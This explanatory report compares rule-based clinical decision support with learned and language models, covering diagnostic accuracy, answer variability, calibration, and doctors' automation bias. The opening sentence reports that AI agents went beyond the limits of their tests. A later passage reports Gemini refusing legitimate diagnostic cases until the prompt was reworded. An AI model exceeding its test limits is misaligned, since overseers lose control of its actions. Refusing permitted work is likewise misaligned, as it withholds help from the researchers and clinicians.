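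AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents went beyond the limits of their tests. A badly chosen reward is only one possible explanation.

### What later studies measured

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023), Yu and Huang still described a "severe evaluation challenge" for learned sepsis policies. They proposed a reward that combines the main factors behind patients' deaths with indicators from treatment guidelines, and a new way to estimate a policy's value. The reward may give a policy more useful feedback during a long stay, but the value estimate still comes from old records.

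Other researchers have tested how doctors use the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggested doses for 24 patient scenarios. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose treatments for sepsis cases, and experts' ratings determined which treatment was best. That study also used patient records kept out of training to estimate the value of its recommended treatments. These experiments can show whether advice changes a prescription, but they can't show whether the patient lives longer.

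A trial that measured survival would have to be large. If 20% of patients die under normal care and the policy could reduce that to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

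## DXplain and language models on the same diagnostic cases

Massachusetts General Hospital gave the same 36 diagnostic cases to DXplain, its own expert-built program, and to two large language models, ChatGPT and Gemini. This compared expert-built and learned systems on the same job, whereas researchers compared Watson for Oncology and the AI Clinician with doctors.

### How DXplain ranks diseases

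A doctor enters a patient's *findings* (symptoms, signs and test results), and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Massachusetts General Hospital began building the program in 1984. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* that it contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings.

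Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease* describes a slightly smaller version, in which the average profile has 53 findings. Each link between a finding and a disease has two numbers, one for how often the finding occurs in the disease and one for how strongly it suggests the disease. These can differ widely. Nearly everyone with measles has a fever, for example, but a fever hardly suggests measles. The white spots that measles causes inside the cheeks point almost only to measles. DXplain also stores how important it is to explain each finding, how common each disease is, and how much it would matter if a doctor missed the disease.

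The program combines these values with a modified form of Bayesian logic. In the standard form, the odds between diseases $A$ and $B$ after a finding $f$ are

$$\frac{P(A \mid f)}{P(B \mid f)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(f \mid A)}{P(f \mid B)}$$

Suppose $A$ is 100 times as common as $B$, and fever occurs in 40% of patients with $A$ and 80% of patients with $B$. A patient with a fever is still 50 times as likely to have $A$ as $B$. If the patient also has a finding that occurs in 0.2% of patients with $A$ and 60% of patients with $B$, the odds shift toward $B$ by a factor of 300, and $B$ becomes six times as likely as $A$. This calculation assumes that the two findings are independent within each disease. DXplain records how common a disease is on a scale of only four levels, from very common to very rare, so its ranking is rougher than this calculation.

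A doctor can click on any disease in the list to see which findings support it and which further findings would strengthen the case.

### How a language model names a disease

A language model has no table of diseases. Its developers train a neural network to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Given a description of a patient, the network calculates a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities are

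$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the *temperature*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the first diagnosis in the list will be pneumonia with a probability of 60% and a blood clot in the lung with a probability of 40%. Two runs on the same patient will then often begin differently. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and near zero the software always picks pneumonia. The rest of the list also depends on that choice, because each new token depends on all the text before it.

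Everything in the description can affect the scores, including its tone and the order of the symptoms. If a doctor asks for reasons, the model also writes those token by token. They may be good reasons, but they aren't a record of how the model reached the diagnosis.

### Thirty-six unpublished cases

Three academic medical centres had based the 36 cases on real patients more than 20 years earlier. The cases were difficult, and their writers had removed any detail that would give away the diagnosis. Feldman and colleagues found no sign that the cases had been published, so they were probably not in the language models' training data.

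The language models were given the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain can't read a narrative, so six doctors from outside its team marked the findings, three to a case. Feldman and Hoffer, who didn't know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three had marked and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The next table shows how many cases had the right diagnosis on the list when DXplain was given all the findings.

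| Right diagnosis listed (of 36 cases) | DXplain | ChatGPT, version 4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results, in the top 25 | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| With laboratory results, in the top 5 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Without laboratory results, in the top 25 | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Without laboratory results, in the top 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

With laboratory results, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in three more cases than ChatGPT, or in one more if only the top five diagnoses count. None of the differences was statistically significant. The hospital's parent organisation nevertheless announced the study under the title *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*.

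The institution that developed DXplain ran the test. DXplain's score depends partly on the doctors who read the cases and entered the findings, while the language models worked directly from the case text. The models were the versions available in March 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times.

Another test of ChatGPT on the same cases suggests that its score depends a lot on the set-up. Feldman and colleagues cite a study by Rutledge in which ChatGPT's top six diagnoses included the right one in 61% of cases, or about 22 of the 36. They regard this as close to their own figure of 23, but theirs counts the top 25 diagnoses. In their test, the top five included the right diagnosis in only 13 cases, and adding a sixth is unlikely to account for the difference of nine cases. Asking for 25 diagnoses may have changed their order, or the answers may have been judged differently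 in the two studies.

### What each system missed

DXplain's knowledge base included all 36 diagnoses, so the study couldn't test what happens when a patient has a disease the program doesn't cover. In nine cases the right diagnosis still didn't reach the top 25 in any version of the test. Feldman and colleagues found several reasons:

- **Vague findings.** Some patients had a rare disease but only common findings, such as fever and chills, so DXplain ranked common diseases above it.
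- **A missing fact.** The profile for cryoglobulinemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins, didn't include one of the proteins found in the patient.
- **A misleading case.** A patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic findings, and the case notes said that a scan had shown no such bleeding.
- **A wrong weight.** A patient with a tear in the aorta had felt chest pain for three weeks. DXplain counted that long duration too heavily against the diagnosis.

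The developers can correct the missing fact and the wrong weight by editing one profile for each, but they would then need to rerun other cases with those findings. The study has no matching list for the language models. To explain a miss by ChatGPT, someone would have to work out what the whole network had learned about the disease. To fix it, they would then have to retrain the network or change the prompt.

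The systems often missed different cases. At least one language model listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so one or more of the three systems found the diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, counting every version of the test. But the three lists together could contain up to 75 suggestions per patient, which would make them much less useful to a doctor.

### Tests of newer models

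*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and at each stage answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment.

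Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time on questions about the list of possible diagnoses.

The scoring explains much of the gap. Each of these questions has several right options, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included all of them and no wrong ones. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fails about 80% of the time. A doctor would probably find many of the failed lists useful, so saying the models "failed 80% of the time" exaggerates how bad their lists were. The models still did worse at this stage than at the others.

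Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the scores. The cases are public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers also switched off web search and optional reasoning modes, features that might have helped the models. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the general practitioner Susana Manso García adds that medical students graded the answers, which introduces some subjectivity. The study didn't include doctors for comparison.

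Two other studies did compare newer models with doctors. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language models graded ten models' diagnoses of hospital patients alongside the diagnoses made on the ward. All three ranked GPT-5.1 first and the ward diagnoses last. The result is impressive if the graders are right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a later test result or an autopsy. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions about prenatal diagnosis. On questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician.

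None of these results shows whether a current model would beat DXplain on the 36 cases. But DXplain's lead was small, and newer models generally did better than older ones in Rao and colleagues' study, so that lead may well have disappeared.

### Repeated runs and reworded cases

DXplain always produces the same list of diagnoses from the same findings until someone edits its knowledge base. Language models' answers vary more, though how much depends on the model and the task.

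For *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) wrote 52 cases, reworded each in four ways, and entered every version three times into Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o. Each model gave an equivalent diagnosis every time. But when he added irrelevant details to ten of the cases, such as a patient's teacup collection, Gemini changed its diagnosis in four and ChatGPT in three. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model that gives consistent answers to repeated questions can still change its diagnosis when irrelevant details are added.

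Longer answers vary even with the temperature at zero. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) compared exercise plans that three models wrote for six patients, 20 times each. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the average similarity between plans was 0.955 for GPT-4.1 and 0.903 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tiny rounding differences on the servers may contribute by changing which token scores highest.

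The tone of a case description can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models decide whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see a doctor, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the descriptions more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16.

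Rewriting a description can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over the changes in tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. This selection makes the physicians look consistent almost by definition, but it doesn't explain why the models changed their answers. All five models tested are now old.

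Newer language models are sensitive to the order of the facts. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 cases, one fact at a time. After each fact, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. The researchers then shuffled the facts that came before the evidence was sufficient. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. These figures include cases where the model answered in one order but never in the other, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a hospital could get different advice from the same record by listing the blood tests before the symptoms.

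A model's approach to one patient also does little to predict its approach to the next. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compared how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models reasoned about pairs of cases. The average similarity in reasoning was nearly the same for pairs from one cluster (0.475) as for pairs from different clusters (0.472).

But consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 answered 200 exam questions, each worded five ways, and on 77 of them it chose the same wrong answer all five times. A doctor who asked it one of those questions five times would have become more confident in a wrong answer. DXplain would also have repeated its mistake about the torn aorta every time.

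### Confidence and accuracy

Unstable answers would be less of a problem if a model's confidence showed which ones to trust. Researchers often measure how closely confidence matches accuracy with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If 60 answers have a confidence of 90% but 45 are right (75%), and 40 have a confidence of 60% but 22 are right (55%), the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

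Feng and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its top choice among the ten diagnoses, not by what it wrote about its confidence. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest error of the seven models tested this way, at 31 points. With its reasoning mode on, the error rose to 74 points and accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. The error and accuracy figures presumably cover different sets of answers, because a model that was right 37% of the time and always fully confident would have an error of only 63 points. The direction of the change is clearer than its exact size, since reasoning increased the error in all seven models.

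This seems to conflict with Rao and colleagues' finding that models designed for reasoning did better. But Rao's team asked questions at fixed points, whereas Feng's models chose when to answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 94% of cases, compared with 37% without it. It evidently used the extra reasoning to settle on a diagnosis instead of waiting for more facts. The models generally had the knowledge they needed. Those that waited until the evidence was sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%.

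Deciding when evidence becomes sufficient requires judgement. Feng and colleagues used three other language models for this and kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

### The terms a doctor enters

DXplain's output varies too, but the variation comes from its users. In the 36-case study, the doctors agreed well on which facts were findings, but not on which findings were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three readers picked the same finding as relevant only 20% of the time, and half of the relevant findings were picked by just one reader. Doctors currently enter only the findings they think are relevant into DXplain, so three doctors with the same patient could easily get three different lists of diagnoses.

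Those choices affect the result. When laboratory results were included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases with all the findings and 23 with only the relevant ones. That three-case difference is as large as DXplain's lead over ChatGPT. In *DXplain for Differential Diagnoses* (2024), on the Lane Blog of Stanford's medical library, a contributor describes changing the findings for fun to get the rarest diseases to the top of the list.

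The fixed vocabulary also loses information. If a doctor types "dyslipidemia", which covers any abnormal level of blood fats, the program offers "hyperlipidemia", which means high levels. That would be wrong for a patient whose only problem is too little protective cholesterol. DXplain records a laboratory value only as high, low or normal. Feldman and colleagues treated values within 5% of the normal range as normal, so with an upper limit of 100, a result of 104 counted as normal and 106 as high.

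On the other hand, a patient's tone can affect DXplain only through what the doctor enters. The teacups can't affect it either, because presumably no finding in its vocabulary describes them.

### Two ways to decline

A *fluent wrong answer* is one that reads like a right one. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes this problem in systems that answer questions from a database, such as how many beds were free on a ward overnight. If a language model writes the database query and gets it wrong, the user still sees a plausible number in a confidently worded sentence. If a system is right 85% of the time but can't show which answers are wrong, the user has to check all of them.

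One remedy is for the system to estimate its confidence and decline to answer when the estimate is low, which Wu calls *statistical abstention*. This works only as well as the estimate. Suppose a hospital shows a diagnosis only if the model's confidence is at least 90%, but the model is right in just 60% of those cases. Then 40 of every 100 diagnoses the doctor sees are wrong.

The alternative is *structural abstention*, in which the system can express only the questions it can answer. In Wu's design, a language model helps the user phrase a request. Ordinary software then either matches the request to a question on a fixed list or reports that it can't. If there is a match, the user sees the question in plain words and confirms it before the software looks up the answer. The language model may word the reply, but it never produces the number. The system needs no confidence estimate because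 it can't answer a request that matches nothing on the list.

The drawback is that the system rejects reasonable questions that nobody planned for. It can also fail if the user confirms the wrong question without reading it carefully, or if someone wrote the underlying query badly. Wu bases the design on a system he led at Apple but publishes no performance figures, so readers can't tell how often it declined to answer or how often users confirmed the wrong question.

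DXplain abstains only at the input stage, where a doctor can't enter a finding that the program has no term for. For *An open access medical knowledge base*, six practitioners tried DXplain and two similar programs and noted each time they could find no matching term. But once DXplain has some findings, it produces a ranked list of diseases. In the nine cases it missed, nothing in the ranking showed that the right disease was absent. MYCIN, by contrast, warned users when they asked about an infection outside its scope.

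Language models also refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Halfway through the 36 cases, Gemini replied that it was only a language model and couldn't respond. It complied after the researchers changed the first sentence of the prompt to "To the best of your ability as a language model". Users therefore can't learn much from such a refusal about whether an answer is safe to use.

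Feng and colleagues built a system that requires a language model to justify its diagnosis before submitting it. The system retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart, checks which facts support each candidate, and blocks the diagnosis if the cited evidence doesn't support it. On their own benchmark, this raised the accuracy of five models by 12 to 51 percentage points. Just delaying the diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient also helped a lot, but a hospital has no one to mark that point in advance.

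### A language model that reads and rules that decide

Feldman and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of system by having a language model extract findings from a patient's notes and enter them into DXplain, but they report only preliminary work. Color Health's cancer system, described by Al-Dajani and colleagues, already divides the work this way, with written rules acting on a language model's "yes", "no" and "unknown" answers.

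Suppose, as an invented example, that one rule recommends genetic testing if

$$\text{breast cancer} \;\wedge\; (\text{aged 50 or under at diagnosis} \;\vee\; \text{close relative with ovarian cancer})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The patient has breast cancer, which doctors diagnosed when she was 62, so the result depends on her relatives. An old letter in her record mentions that her mother had ovarian cancer, but a recent form has "none" under family history. The language model answers "no" to the question about relatives and cites the form. The software then applies the rule correctly and doesn't recommend the test.

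The rule and the logic are right, but the advice is wrong. If the system stores the "no", it will give the same wrong advice every time. The doctor can correct the "no", but the cited sentence supports it, so the doctor would have to know about the letter or look for it.

Software can check that a cited sentence appears in the record. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models support clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4 scored about 98% in each of three runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 56% and 59%. A stronger model therefore removes most invented quotations, but the sentence on the form was a genuine quotation.

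Small error rates also add up. If the recommendations for a patient depend on 20 answers, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about one patient in three will have at least one wrong answer. Many of those errors won't change the advice. The system described by Al-Dajani and colleagues gives no confidence scores for its answers, so the doctor can't tell which of the 20 to check first. The researchers suggest adding scores, which would bring back the problem of calibration. They also acknowledge that language models are bad at calculating dates, and a wrong date could lead to the wrong age at diagnosis.

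The rules can also fail. A hospital can add its own rules to national guidelines, and when the two conflict, the system follows whichever has the higher priority. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule could unintentionally override part of a national one. Experts can find such a fault more easily than a wrong answer about one patient, because they can read both rules and test them on invented patients.

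The most serious errors may be those that turn "unknown" into "no". If the record doesn't mention the patient's relatives, the language model should output "unknown", so that the software can leave the recommendation open and prompt the doctor to ask her. If the model outputs "no" instead, the rule gives a definite result and nobody asks.

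## How doctors respond when the computer's advice is wrong

In most of these cases, a doctor makes the final decision and is supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. The doctor can fail by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a computer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to think about.

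### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software can check the order against written rules and warn of problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert and give a reason. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

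A high override rate isn't necessarily bad, because many alerts are unnecessary. So in many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Combination of two drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
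| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The judges within a study usually agreed, so most of this variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the studies' criteria. Five of the studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports the lowest overall rate of appropriate overrides. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts about patients' kidney function, and only 85 of the 289 overrides the researchers checked were appropriate. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest.

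That pattern fits *alert fatigue*, which *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines as doctors responding less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. A doctor may have too much work and too many alerts to sort through, or may stop noticing an alert that keeps coming back. Hiding repeated alerts would help with the second problem but might do little for a doctor who is too busy.

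*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts 40% of alerts when one appears would accept about 10% when five appear (0.4 × 0.7⁴).

Needless alerts also teach doctors to dismiss alerts without reading them, a habit that is nearly always right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 alerts reviewed (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share for all drugs is probably higher. But a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right 93% of the time and missed all 28 relevant ones.

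Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the alerts that doctors mostly override for good reasons, such as those about duplicate drugs and allergies. Hospitals could make these less intrusive or turn some off. Doctors would then have fewer distractions, but they can't review an alert that never appears, as happened with the amiodarone rule that Wright and colleagues investigated.

### A wrong reading on an electrocardiogram

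An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines also print a diagnosis, traditionally by applying written criteria to measurements such as the time between waves. Doctors can compare the diagnosis with the tracing, so they should be well placed to catch mistakes.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) tested 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) on the same case and ECG. Some copies of the ECG included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The wrong reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

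The computer reading may have made residents more confident in a mistake they had already made. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the computer reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. A hospital that checked only whether doctors had copied the wrong diagnosis would have missed this effect. The experiment used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other errors.

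The same thing happens in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom the software had diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they didn't need.

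In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 automated ECG readings. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures don't show which changes were right.

### A biased model and its heat maps

Regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could help doctors notice when a learned model was biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study described by The Hospitalist. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine invented cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic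 obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

In six of the cases, participants also saw a model's score for each condition, and in three of those six the model had a deliberate bias that imitated the kind of shortcut real models learn. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the bias depended on the participant's group. The model always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

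About half the participants also saw a heat map on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50, marking the areas that had most affected the prediction. For the biased predictions, these areas were unrelated to the condition, and the researchers expected participants to notice. The next table shows how accuracy changed from a baseline of 73% without advice.

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
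|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did little to prevent the fall in accuracy, most of which came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have. A heat map is a poor way to expose this kind of bias because it can show that the model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, but not that the patient's age determined the score. A doctor could have immediately rejected a written rule such as "aged 80 or over, therefore pneumonia". The study was an online survey, so participants couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray.

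Explanations of this kind may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

Doctors may also follow wrong advice because earlier advice was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions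 themselves. The radiologists were responding to what they believed about the source, so the result could apply to both expert-built and learned systems.

### Language models and doctors trained to use them

Training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

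Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the other three cases were unaffected, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice on those same cases, so part of the gap may come from the help that advice gave them rather than from harm done by the errors. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

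A later trial of 72 trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again put errors into three of six recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The warning might work less well on a language model's own mistakes, because the rating models may share those mistakes and can probably detect planted errors more easily.

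### What a doctor needs in order to disagree

To overrule a computer with good reason, a doctor needs evidence besides its advice and time to examine it. The ECG tracing provides that evidence, but a busy doctor may read only the printed diagnosis. Doctors also need to know when the system tends to fail. MYCIN's notice about infections it didn't cover gave users a reason to discount its advice, but nobody told Jabbour's participants that the model overdiagnosed pneumonia in people over 80.

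The doctor also needs a reason that can be checked. When a doctor asked WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was using, and the doctor could compare each of the rule's conditions with the patient. A language model's explanation isn't a record of how it reached the diagnosis, so checking it can't reveal everything that influenced the answer. Checking a displayed rule has limits too, because all its conditions can be true while a more important rule is missing.

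Doctors have something specific to check when advice links to published sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

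The doctors also rated whether the sources supported the model's answer. When the model was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they did. The sources were some help, since the model was right more often when the doctors found support, but a genuine, relevant source can still appear beside a wrong answer. The researchers didn't randomly assign the support, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

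Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive no advice, a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

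Their other figures make that doubtful. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so the radiologists had better advice to follow. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it wasn't significant in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The ranked list was the most misleading format, as radiologists followed its first choice 63% to 80% of the time when that choice was wrong.

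None of these experiments gave doctors the same wrong advice from both an expert-built program and a learned one. Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because a drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, while a diagnostic suggestion may arrive before the doctor has decided anything. High override rates for drug alerts therefore don't show that doctors are better at resisting wrong advice when it comes from written rules. A fair test would use the same cases and the same wrong diagnosis, and randomly vary whether the doctor sees a rule or a fluent explanation.

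### Whether advice helps overall

Advice can mislead doctors in some cases and still improve their decisions on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. Neither of the last two trials showed a clear advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone, so the doctors' review didn't reliably improve accuracy.

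The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations, and the researchers concluded that a pathologist had adopted the model's error in 12 of these.

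The figures from Jabbour's study give a rough break-even point. Without heat maps, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased one took away 11.3. If a fraction $q$ of cases get the biased advice, the gains and losses cancel when

$$2.9(1-q) = 11.3q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.20$. Advice would therefore help on average if fewer than about one case in five were affected. This assumes that doctors respond to rare errors as they did to frequent ones, but they may check less carefully when the system is nearly always right. An average gain is also little comfort to a group of patients for whom the model is always wrong.

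### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on the computer's advice for long enough may become worse at working without it and less able to notice what the computer missed. The experiments on wrong advice can't show how often this happens, because each tested doctors on a fixed set of cases instead of following them for months or years.

Doctors could lose skills by relying on either expert-built or learned systems. If a program always worked out the doses for patients with kidney disease, for instance, doctors might forget how to do it themselves. Hospitals could measure any loss of skill by regularly giving doctors some cases without advice, which would also keep them in practice.

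## How the two kinds of system are tested and regulated

Doctors miss many of a computer's mistakes, so hospitals need evidence about a system before anyone relies on it. Engineers can analyse written rules as logic without running any cases, but they mostly have to test a learned system by running it on many cases and counting the failures. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to draw a line between the two kinds of system, but in different places.

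### Checking rules as logic

Siala and colleagues treat the check of a rule base as a series of yes-or-no questions. Let $L_i$ be the conditions of rule $i$, and let $B$ be background knowledge, meaning facts that hold for every possible patient. Two rules with different conclusions conflict if a possible patient could meet the conditions of both, so that

$$B \wedge L_i \wedge L_j$$

can be true. With $r$ rules, a gap exists if a possible patient could meet the conditions of none of them, so that

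$$B \wedge \neg L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg L_r$$

can be true, where $\neg$ means "not". A program called a SAT solver either finds values that make such a formula true, which amounts to an example patient, or proves that there are none.

Suppose a drug program has two rules: patients under 12 get half a dose, and patients over 60 kg get a full dose. The solver might return an 11-year-old who weighs 65 kg, who fits both rules, and a 40-year-old who weighs 55 kg, who fits neither. The solver also needs background knowledge. If the half-dose rule applied only to babies under one, the solver would still report a conflict for a 65 kg baby until someone entered the fact that no baby weighs that much.

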